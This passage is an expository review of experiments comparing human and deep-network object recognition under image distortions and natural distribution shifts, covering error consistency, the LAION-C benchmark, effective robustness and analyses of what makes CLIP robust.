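Researchers show people and networks the same blurred or rotated pictures to measure how often each names the object correctly, because theorems do not settle this. Many of these experiments follow the procedure in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). A person looks at a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then at a noise pattern for another 200 milliseconds, and then clicks on the icon for one of 16 kinds of object, such as bear, bottle or truck. Guessing scores 6.25%. The categories are everyday ones because few people know all 1,000 used in ImageNet, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. To get one of the 16 answers from a network, the experimenters added up the probabilities it gave to all the breeds of dog, all the types of truck and so on, and took the largest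 total. Later experiments used averages instead, so that categories with many subtypes would not have an advantage.

The networks in the 2018 experiments passed signals only from input to output, while the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones. Showing people an image briefly, followed by noise, limits this feedback. This makes the comparison fairer to the networks, but people may rely on the feedback when an image is hard to make out.

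The 2018 experiments covered 12 kinds of distortion, most of them at seven or eight strengths. Contrast, for instance, ranged from 100% to 1%. Nearly every experiment had five or six participants, and there were 82,880 trials in total. The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with blur, rotation and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. People's wrong answers stayed spread over the 16 categories as the pictures got worse, while ResNet-152 labelled almost every image a bottle when the noise was strong.

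Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. A network trained on eight distortions at once did well on all of them but scored only 11 to 14% on the one kind of noise left out of its training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

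This is a problem for the idea that dense sampling turns extrapolation into interpolation. Training on a distortion made networks robust to it, but training on eight distortions together did not make them robust to a ninth that seems closely related. People had never practised on many of these distortions either. Geirhos and colleagues mention the no free lunch theorem in a footnote and reply that human accuracy shows one system can do well on many distortions at once.

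### Counting shared errors

Two years later, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency (κ) as a way to compare people and networks picture by picture. One of their experiments used 160 silhouettes, on which people averaged 75% and networks 54%. Suppose that a person names 120 of the silhouettes correctly, a network names 86, and their answers overlap like this:

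| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 48 |
| Person wrong | 14 | 26 |

They are right together or wrong together on 98 of the 160 pictures, or 61.25%. From their accuracies alone, one would expect 0.75 × 0.5375 + 0.25 × 0.4625, or about 51.9%. So

$$\kappa = \frac{0.6125 - 0.5188}{1 - 0.5188} \approx 0.19$$

The two accuracies also limit how high κ can go. Even if the person had been right on all 86 pictures that the network got right, the person would still have been right on 34 that the network got wrong, and κ would be 0.56. κ can reach 1 only if both are equally accurate. A network much better than people therefore cannot have high error consistency with them, however similar the two are in other ways.

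*Beyond accuracy* compared people with 16 standard networks on silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On line drawings and cue-conflict pictures, κ between people and networks was close to zero. In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. CORnet-S, a recurrent network that some researchers then considered the best model of the primate visual system, made much the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50. The paper treats similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy, because different strategies can produce the same answers.

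### Networks trained on more pictures

By 2021, some networks had been trained on hundreds of times as many pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets used graded distortions, mostly the same ones as in 2018, with four people per set. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The people completed 85,120 trials in total. Several people saw each picture, so their errors could be compared with one another's as well as with the models'.

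| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP learned to match pictures with their accompanying text, and Noisy Student learned partly from labels that another network produced. The two ResNet-50 networks share an architecture, but the second trained on about 700 times as many pictures. It was almost 12 percentage points more accurate, yet its errors were hardly more like people's. For comparison, error consistency between two people on these pictures is about 0.39, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026).

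The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, low contrast and rotation. People remained more accurate on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred photographs. These five remove an object's fine texture or make it misleading, so the viewer has to rely on overall shape. More accurate models also made errors more like people's on these five sets, but not on the other 12. This may be partly because, once a model is more accurate than people, any further gain in accuracy lowers the highest κ it can reach.

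Training data seems to have affected the networks' errors more than architecture did. On the repainted photographs, κ was 0.56 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two architectures trained on ImageNet. It was 0.09 between that ResNet-50 and another trained only on repainted photographs. The two values were much closer for silhouettes, at 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, meaning features that happen to predict the label in those data.

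People in this experiment saw each image for 200 milliseconds, and the paper acknowledges that they might do better with more time. Its averages also leave out any distortion strength at which people scored below 20%. This is reasonable because comparing errors is pointless when people are guessing, but it excludes the conditions in which a model could have had its largest lead.

### LAION-C

Models trained on pictures from the web have probably already seen blur, noise and low contrast, so a high score on these no longer shows that a model can handle something new. Li, Klein and colleagues designed *LAION-C* to get around this, with six distortions meant to be rare even on the web:

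- Mosaic divides the picture into tiles and replaces each with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched moves parts of the picture sideways and shifts its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short line segments, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- Geometric Shapes lays 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures over the picture.
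- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs onto it.
- Luminance Checkerboard changes the brightness of the cells of a grid in a checkerboard pattern.

The test applies six distortions at five strengths to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories, which makes about 131,000 pictures. The researchers ran 58 vision models and tested 19 students in the laboratory. Each student saw 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials across all students. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to choose an answer. The practice pictures had different distortions so that the students would not learn the test distortions in advance.

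| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

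EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall score. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best models did about as well as the best people, though people beat every model at the strongest setting of Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best models were far ahead. Older networks did much worse, with a ResNet-50 averaging 19.9% over the whole test.

Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept both pictures and text. GPT-4o scored 54.1% overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person's score. On Mosaic, however, they scored 42.8% and 34.9%, well below the average person's 50.8%. These scores are two years old and may be a poor guide to the models that have since replaced them.

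To check that the distorted pictures contained enough information to be recognised, the researchers took a vision transformer trained on 2 billion web pictures and trained it further on more than 336,000 distorted ones. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. As in 2018, direct experience of a distortion greatly improved accuracy. The gains also imply that neither people nor the original model had come close to using all the information in the pictures.

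### Is this superhuman robustness?

*LAION-C* reports that models now outperform humans, where humans used to outperform models. That is mostly right for accuracy on these pictures. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best person is somewhat unfair, because each student seems to have seen only two of the distortions. That leaves about six people per distortion, and the "best person" may differ from one row of the table to the next. A score based on 300 pictures also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The small differences on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines therefore mean little. But choosing the best of 58 models can't explain the other three rows, where EVA-G alone beats the best person by 18 to 41 points.

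The choice of images can affect a comparison as much as the choice of people and networks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or coarsened photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At that point, a tiny further change lowered human accuracy by 0.71 on average, but lowered the computer models' accuracy by only 0.14. This apparently basic difference between human and machine vision reversed when later researchers let a network's failures determine the crops, and the network's accuracy dropped more than people's. LAION-C set the strength of each distortion so that either people or a particular vision transformer could only guess at the highest level, so the size of each gap between people and networks depends partly on those settings.

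Limited viewing time is a weaker objection to LAION-C than to the earlier experiments, because people saw each image for 2.5 seconds instead of 200 milliseconds. With unlimited time they could still do better, especially on Mosaic, where they could study the arrangement of the tiles. More time seems unlikely to raise human accuracy on Geometric Shapes from 34% to 81%, but nobody has tested this.

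The background is a more serious problem. At the strongest setting, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and some models still name it correctly. Li and colleagues think that these models use whatever remains visible of the surroundings. Having only 16 categories makes this easier. If the visible part of a picture is open water, fish and boat are better guesses than chair or clock. People use the background too, but relying on it may cause a model to fail when the object appears somewhere unusual, even as it raises the model's score on Stickers. An experiment could test for this by placing the same objects on unrelated backgrounds before adding the stickers, but LAION-C does not include one.

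It is also uncertain how new the distortions were to the models. The researchers compared features of LAION-C pictures with those of pictures from LAION, a large collection from the web. The distance between the two sets was about 70 on a standard scale, compared with about 40 for an older test with ordinary blur and noise. Models also score lower on LAION-C than on the older test. Both results suggest that the distortions are less familiar, but the distance was measured using features from another network, and the lower scores could simply mean that the pictures are harder for anyone.

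The EVA models were trained by masked image modelling, in which a network predicts the hidden parts of a picture. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain their success with hidden objects, but the evidence is mixed. BEiT-v2, another family trained this way, reached 43.8% on Stickers, higher than nearly all the other models listed, but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes. For most of the models, the distortions were the only unfamiliar part of the test, because the underlying photographs came from ImageNet, the collection used for their training or its final stage.

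People have done better on other tests. When Ollikka and colleagues showed objects in unusual poses, people with unlimited viewing time did far better than the five vision networks. That lead disappeared when people saw the pictures only briefly, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people with unlimited time. Models had already overtaken people on rotated photographs in 2021, but those were flat pictures turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and shown for 200 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues turned the object itself, which reveals sides that photographs seldom show.

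Lönnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that people also still do better than networks at recognizing objects drawn as fragmented contours, which requires combining separate pieces of outline. This fits the pattern from 2021, when people did better on sketches, silhouettes and line drawings. It also fits LAION-C fairly well, because people did relatively best on the three distortions that break up edges and textures throughout the picture and relatively worst on two that cover parts of it and one that changes its brightness. The best networks therefore seem more robust than people to some distortions, but not in general.

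### How the mistakes differ

Error consistency (κ) between people and models on LAION-C ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's text, or from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the figure caption. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more like people, which may be true but cannot be established from error consistency alone. On Geometric Shapes, the average person scored 34.3% and EVA-G 81.0%. With accuracies this different, κ over the whole set could not exceed about 0.22, even if EVA-G recognised every picture that the person did. LAION-C also has no human benchmark, because only one person saw each picture, so consistency between people cannot be calculated. The comparison by Xu and colleagues does have such a benchmark, so it is better evidence that a gap remains.

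Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer was given. If a person mistakes a dog for a cat and a network mistakes the same dog for a bottle, they count as agreeing. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalyzed the 2018 data to study which categories were mistaken for which, focusing on asymmetry. If a network calls 20% of dogs bottles but only 2% of bottles dogs, the asymmetry for that pair is 18 percentage points. The 16 categories form 120 pairs.

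People showed some asymmetry in 71% of the pairs, averaging 4.2 points in those pairs. Networks showed it in 54% of the pairs, but the average was 14.1 points. Networks thus tend to give a few answers too often, as ResNet-152 did with bottles, while people's confusions are weaker and more widely spread. Training on distorted pictures brought the overall asymmetry of some networks down to about the human level, but the pattern still differed from people's. Networks trained on a mixture of distortions had asymmetries in 58% of the pairs, averaging only 2.5 points.

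The share of asymmetric pairs is a fragile measure because any difference above practically zero counts, so one careless click can add a pair to the human total. People who guess at random on hard pictures will produce many small asymmetries even if they have no stable tendency to confuse one category with another. The difference in the average strength of the asymmetries is more convincing. Caglar and colleagues also tested 15 later models, including vision transformers, and found all the families more asymmetric overall than people.

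In a second paper, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, the same researchers treat each observer as a noisy channel that receives the true category of a picture and puts out an answer. If 16 categories are equally common, a perfect observer transmits 4 bits per picture, and one who guesses transmits none. Rate-distortion theory describes how few bits a channel can get by with if its mistakes must not be too costly on average:

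$$R(D) = \min_{q(y|x)\,:\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(x,y)] \le D} I(X;Y)$$

Here ρ(x,y) is the penalty for answering y when the true category is x, D is the highest average penalty allowed, and I(X;Y) is the information the answers carry about the true categories. The minimum is over all channels q, where a channel gives the probability of each answer for each true category. R(D) falls as D rises because an observer who is allowed a higher average penalty needs less information.

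The researchers don't know the penalty for each kind of mistake in advance, so they estimate it from each observer's confusions. If a person often mistakes cats for dogs but never for trucks, the model assigns a low penalty to confusing cats with dogs and a high one to confusing them with trucks. They then compute the whole curve and measure how steep it is and how much its slope varies. They interpret a gentle, even slope as graceful decline and a steep, uneven one as sudden collapse.

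The study compared people with 18 models. Most of the model families had steeper or less even curves than people, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its curve was both steeper and less even. Vision transformers were the exception on evenness, where they did not differ significantly from people. Networks trained on mixtures of distortions, or on one distortion each, became more accurate than people and had more even curves. Another group trained on distorted pictures moved closer to the human curve but lost accuracy.

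These curves are estimates from a model, not direct records of how accuracy falls as a picture gets worse. Caglar and colleagues report that the relation between a curve's unevenness and the actual decline in accuracy depends on the type of distortion. In their other paper, they find that asymmetry is related to the shape of the curve, but that accuracy largely accounts for this relation. Both papers rely on human data from 2018 and 2021 and on models from about the same period. They show that patterns of error can differ even when accuracy is equal, but not whether the models of 2026 still have these patterns.

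The training objective might make a network's errors more human, even if more data alone does little. Chang Ortega and colleagues compare two kinds of objective. A discriminative network learns the probability of a label given a picture, p(y|x), which is all that classification needs. A generative network learns the probability of the picture, p(x), so it has to represent what pictures are generally like. Earlier comparisons usually involved networks that also differed in size, architecture and training data. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that another 2026 study reproduced part of the apparent advantage of generative models by blurring the inputs to a discriminative one.

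Their own experiment keeps everything except the objective fixed. It uses a type of network that can learn both probabilities at once, since

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y|x) + \log p(x)$$

They trained 11 versions with different weights on the two terms, from purely discriminative to purely generative, and compared them with people in six ways. One was error consistency on distorted pictures from Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. The others included judgements of how glossy a surface looks, the choice between shape and texture in cue-conflict pictures, and which parts of a picture people find useful for recognising an object. In all six comparisons, the most human-like network was trained on a mixture of the two terms, often with about equal weights.

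The fact that no extreme version won any of the six comparisons is only weak evidence for mixing objectives. Nine of the 11 versions are mixtures, so if the winner were random, a mixture would win all six about 30% of the time. Purely generative training also uses no labels, so it would be expected to do poorly at naming objects. The clustering of the best results near the middle is stronger evidence, because random variation would not produce it. It means that a network can become more like people without having more parameters or seeing more pictures, so the forecast by Hasson and colleagues should consider the training objective as well as size and data. However, the networks in this experiment were much smaller in scale than those that beat people on LAION-C, and nobody has yet shown that a mixed objective would make the largest models' errors more human without reducing their accuracy.

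## What data and architecture each contribute to robustness

Software can add blur, noise and stickers to pictures, but pictures also differ without such editing. For example, one may show a chair on its side in a bathroom, or a dog drawn in pencil. Researchers call these differences natural distribution shifts, and they have tested many trained networks on them to find out what the more robust ones have in common.

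*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 networks that sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. The test sets included ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs that other researchers collected using ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects rotated, from odd viewpoints and against random backgrounds. They also included black-and-white sketches from ImageNet-Sketch and paintings, sculptures and other renditions from ImageNet-R.

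### Effective robustness

A network's accuracy on a shifted test depends heavily on its general accuracy. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points from the standard test, compared with five for the first.

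To separate general accuracy from robustness, they plotted standard accuracy against shifted accuracy for 78 ordinary networks, which had trained only on ImageNet's usual training set and without special measures for robustness. The points fell close to a line. Effective robustness is a network's height above that line:

$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

Here $acc_1(f)$ and $acc_2(f)$ are the accuracies of network f on the standard and shifted tests, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for an ordinary network with standard accuracy x. The line fits best on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1 - p)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a step about 18 times as long as going from 50% to 51%. The fitted line is therefore

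$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = m\,\text{logit}(x) + c$$

and β(x) has to be converted back to a percentage before the subtraction.

Noisy Student, the most accurate network in the collection, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts that an ordinary network of that accuracy would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, so its predicted score, β, is 79.7%. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points and scored 80.8%, which gives it an effective robustness of 1.1 points. People do about equally well on the two tests, so a network of this accuracy would need an effective robustness of about 8.6 points to be as robust as a person. Noisy Student achieved about an eighth of that.

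A network can improve on ImageNetV2 while staying on the line that relates ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. Most ImageNet networks of the time lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but the expected loss shrinks as accuracy rises. In principle, a network could reach human accuracy under this shift without leaving the line. Effective robustness measures only the improvement beyond what general accuracy predicts, which is a narrower question than whether networks can match people.

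Effective robustness can also be high even when a training method makes a network less accurate. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that used the worst frame from a short stretch of video. But the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and they want a useful method to do well on both measures.

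### Which networks leave the line

The effective robustness of a few networks on ImageNetV2 shows the general pattern.

| Network | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | -0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | -0.77 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 0.27 |
| PNASNet-5 | ImageNet | 82.7% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million from social media | 81.2% | 1.35 |
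| ResNet-152 | ImageNet with 11,000 categories | 76.2% | 2.09 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million from Google | 79.2% | -0.23 |
| BiT-M R101x3 | ImageNet with about 21,000 categories | 84.8% | -1.35 |

The first four networks have very different architectures, and their accuracies span 26 points, yet all lie within a point of the line. Among the 204 networks, only more varied training data raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably, as the last two rows show. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and on 125, 250 or 500 of its 1,000 categories. This lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

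Robustness to software distortions was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Among networks with extra data or special training, effective robustness on distorted pictures had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A network that handles blur and noise well may therefore be no more robust on new photographs.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models for the same pattern outside ImageNet. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reproduction of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy after a logit-like transformation. For satellite pictures from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example, lay on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern networks. Changing a model's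 size, training length or number of training examples moved the model along the line.

A simple model suggests why the method of training matters so little. Suppose that pictures are points in d dimensions, and that the two categories to be told apart are centred on μ and -μ with spread σ. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and adds a further difference of size s between the categories in a random direction Δ. For a classifier that separates the categories by a flat boundary with weights θ,

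$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_1) + \frac{s}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so the last term nearly vanishes and every such classifier ends up close to one line. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, for instance, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 81.5%, however it was trained.

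The last term can be large only if θ leans towards Δ, which requires information about the shift. Miller and colleagues note that extra training data may supply it. In their experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet left the line on wildlife photographs from new cameras but stayed on it for satellite pictures. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions, while satellite pictures are always taken from directly above. An architecture could presumably supply the information too, if its inductive bias suited the shift, but this was rare in these surveys.

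### Taking CLIP apart

OpenAI's CLIP was far above the line, losing about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual amount. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons: the number of training pictures, their distribution, the captions used in training, the text used at test time to describe the categories, and the contrastive objective. A contrastive objective trains the network to give matching items, such as a picture and its caption, similar codes, and to give other pairs dissimilar ones.

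To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some networks on the pictures and captions the way CLIP was trained, and others as ordinary classifiers on the same pictures. On most of the shifts, both kinds had roughly the same effective robustness, well below CLIP's. Giving a network CLIP's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

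They then did the reverse, keeping the varied pictures but discarding nearly all the language. They used about 15 million Flickr pictures from a collection called YFCC. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to give similar codes to altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a network trained like CLIP on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, well above that of networks trained on ImageNet.

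The other factors contributed little to CLIP's robustness. Contrastive objectives gave almost no effective robustness when the pictures came from ImageNet, and over a hundred variations in the test-time wording gave no real gain. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. They think the captions helped indirectly, by letting OpenAI use a very varied collection without labeling it by hand.

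The evidence about captions and objectives is good because those comparisons used the same images. The evidence against dataset size as a cause is weaker. It comes from the earlier experiments with parts of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and Taori and colleagues say that size might start to matter only in much larger datasets. Comparing ImageNet with YFCC doesn't establish that variety is responsible either, because the two datasets differ in other ways. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls it an open question which of CLIP's differences produce its robustness.

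### Test conditions in the training data

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were designed to be unlike ImageNet, but CLIP may have trained on many sketches and paintings, which, like blur and noise, are common on the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, the web collection used to train an open version of CLIP, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. The open version correctly named about 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart in its training data and up to 69% of those with duplicates there.

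To find out how much the look-alikes mattered, they trained CLIP again without them. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that resembled the test picture more closely. They started from about 201 million pictures, including ImageNet's, and made a separate reduced set for each test set.

| Test | Pictures removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
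|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |

Ordinary ImageNet networks with the same standard accuracy as CLIP would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP beat that score by about 36 points before the look-alikes were removed and by about 31 points afterwards, so the look-alikes account for only about 15% of its lead.

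This does not mean that CLIP can recognise sketches without having seen any. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs in the training set. CLIP may have combined what it learned from those sketches with what it learned from photographs of dogs. Removing every sketch would be a harder test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not attempt it in 2023, because finding all the sketches would take a nearly perfect program, and someone would first have to decide whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as a sketch.

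Whether CLIP's gain is impressive depends on the aim. If the aim is a network that can handle kinds of pictures it has never seen, widening the training data gives up on that aim, because sketches are no longer out-of-distribution once they are in the training set, and the network may do just as badly on the next unfamiliar style. Hasson and colleagues see widening the data as the way a learner becomes robust, so on their view accuracy should rise as the training data come closer to the test pictures. A comparison with people also gives no reason to exclude sketches, since adults have seen plenty of drawings.

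Direct fit predicts the rise from 35% to 69%. It explains the results after the removal less obviously, because CLIP stayed about three times as accurate as an ImageNet network even though its nearest training pictures were no closer to the test pictures. But the procedure equalised only the distance to the single nearest picture. The remaining 193 million pictures probably included far more sketches at a moderate distance than ImageNet does, and those sketches could explain CLIP's advantage under direct fit. Settling the question would require a comparison that also equalises the density of training pictures around each test picture.

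### What makes data rich

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed the half of a 200-million-image dataset that least resembled a given test, and accuracy on that test did not fall. Because they used the test images to choose what to remove, this shows only that the removed half was useless for that test. Still, it suggests that some of the apparent benefit of a larger dataset comes from which images it happens to include.

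In *Rich data drive generalization*, Lampinen makes this argument about language models. He mentions a training dataset in which one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times. Those repetitions total about 3.5 million words, nearly a year of a child's experience by his estimate, but contain only 61 words of unique material. He also argues that variety along one axis can improve generalisation along another, which goes beyond FaceNet, where varied faces help with new faces.

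In a 2024 experiment, Misra and Mahowald kept an unusual grammatical construction out of the training text. Language models could still generalise to it from related constructions, and this grammatical generalisation improved when those constructions had appeared with more varied words. Hill and colleagues (2020) taught two networks the same instructions and tested both on the same new combinations of words. The network that learned by acting in a simulated 3D world got the new combinations right every time, while the one that learned to classify screenshots from that world did much worse.

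Lampinen's post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes a case in which more varied training data changed the kind of solution a network found. Raventós and Paul gave a transformer examples from an unknown linear rule and had it predict the next value. When few rules had appeared in training, the transformer answered as if those were the only ones possible. Above a certain number of training rules, it handled new rules about as well as old ones. If something similar happens with natural data, a network's failure after training on a narrow dataset is weak evidence of how the same architecture would perform after training on a richer one.

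Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, compare these results with experiments on rats, which learn and remember new tasks better after growing up with company, toys or more space. The revised version of their paper also describes a 2026 study by Bonnen and colleagues, in which networks learned to infer camera positions from several views of the same scene. These networks matched people's accuracy at perceiving 3D shape, which large vision models trained to classify pictures had not done. Because the networks differed from those models in both training data and objective, the gain can't be attributed to the data alone. The result may be relevant to vision networks' difficulty with rotated objects.

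Extra variety does not always help, however. Captions are richer than category labels, but they made no difference to effective robustness when Fang and colleagues held the images fixed. Increasing the number of categories from 125 to 500 also made no difference in experiments by Taori and colleagues. Lampinen himself says he has seen little evidence from controlled experiments that experience beyond text improves language models on language-only tests. Without a theory of which kinds of variety help with which shifts, we risk calling data "rich" only because it worked.

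The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers raises different objections in the comments under Lampinen's post. Networks train on orders of magnitude more data than people do, which he takes as a sign that they need more built-in structure. He does not accept training on huge datasets as a substitute for evolution. He also defends simple laboratory experiments against the charge that they are too narrow, because their participants already have a lifetime of varied experience. He says that if a network responds differently from those people when the stimuli change, it has found a different solution, whatever it trained on.

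Lampinen attributes the difference in data to children's richer experience per word. Speech carries information that text lacks, and children also get gestures, shared attention and the sight of what people are talking about. Richer experience and innate structure could each explain part of the difference. Comparing children with networks trained on web-scale data cannot separate the two explanations, because those networks have neither a child's experience nor a child's innate structure. Training networks on the amount of data a child receives is a more direct test.

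### What surveys of trained models cannot establish

Most of the networks in the 2020 survey came from groups that had built them for other purposes. A company with a billion pictures is likely to use a larger network, train it for longer and label the data differently. Even the two ResNet-50 networks in the table differ in their labels and training method as well as their pictures. Networks with more data were more often above the line, but the survey cannot show which of these differences was responsible. Fang and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so their experiments are more informative.

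The finding about architecture is also limited to the architectures and training data in the surveys. For example, architectures that perform alike after training on ImageNet might differ after training on video if only some of them can use motion. A survey in which nearly all the ordinary networks learned from the same still photographs would not reveal this.

A network's effective robustness can rise even as its accuracy falls. A classifier that guesses at random is equally inaccurate on the standard and shifted tests, so the shift doesn't lower its accuracy. Mixing random guesses into a good network's answers can therefore raise its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues found that this explained the apparent gains from some of the wordings they used at test time. Comparing networks of similar standard accuracy avoids the problem, but there is often no ordinary network as accurate as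 the most capable models.

For some shifts, accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict accuracy on shifted data well enough to give a reliable line from which to measure robustness. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. On CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary random noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

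Networks that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when noisy training data is combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer. It also proves, for simple linear classifiers, when such conditions must lead to large errors under a shift. Shortcuts in the data can have the same effect by crowding out more complex features that would still work after the shift. Web-scale datasets contain many wrong labels and shortcuts, so higher standard accuracy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy under shift, even if the two rose together in earlier networks.

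## Images optimised to make networks fail

A network that is highly accurate on ordinary images can fail completely on altered versions that look almost the same. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images. After an attack slightly alters each image, it classifies none of them correctly.

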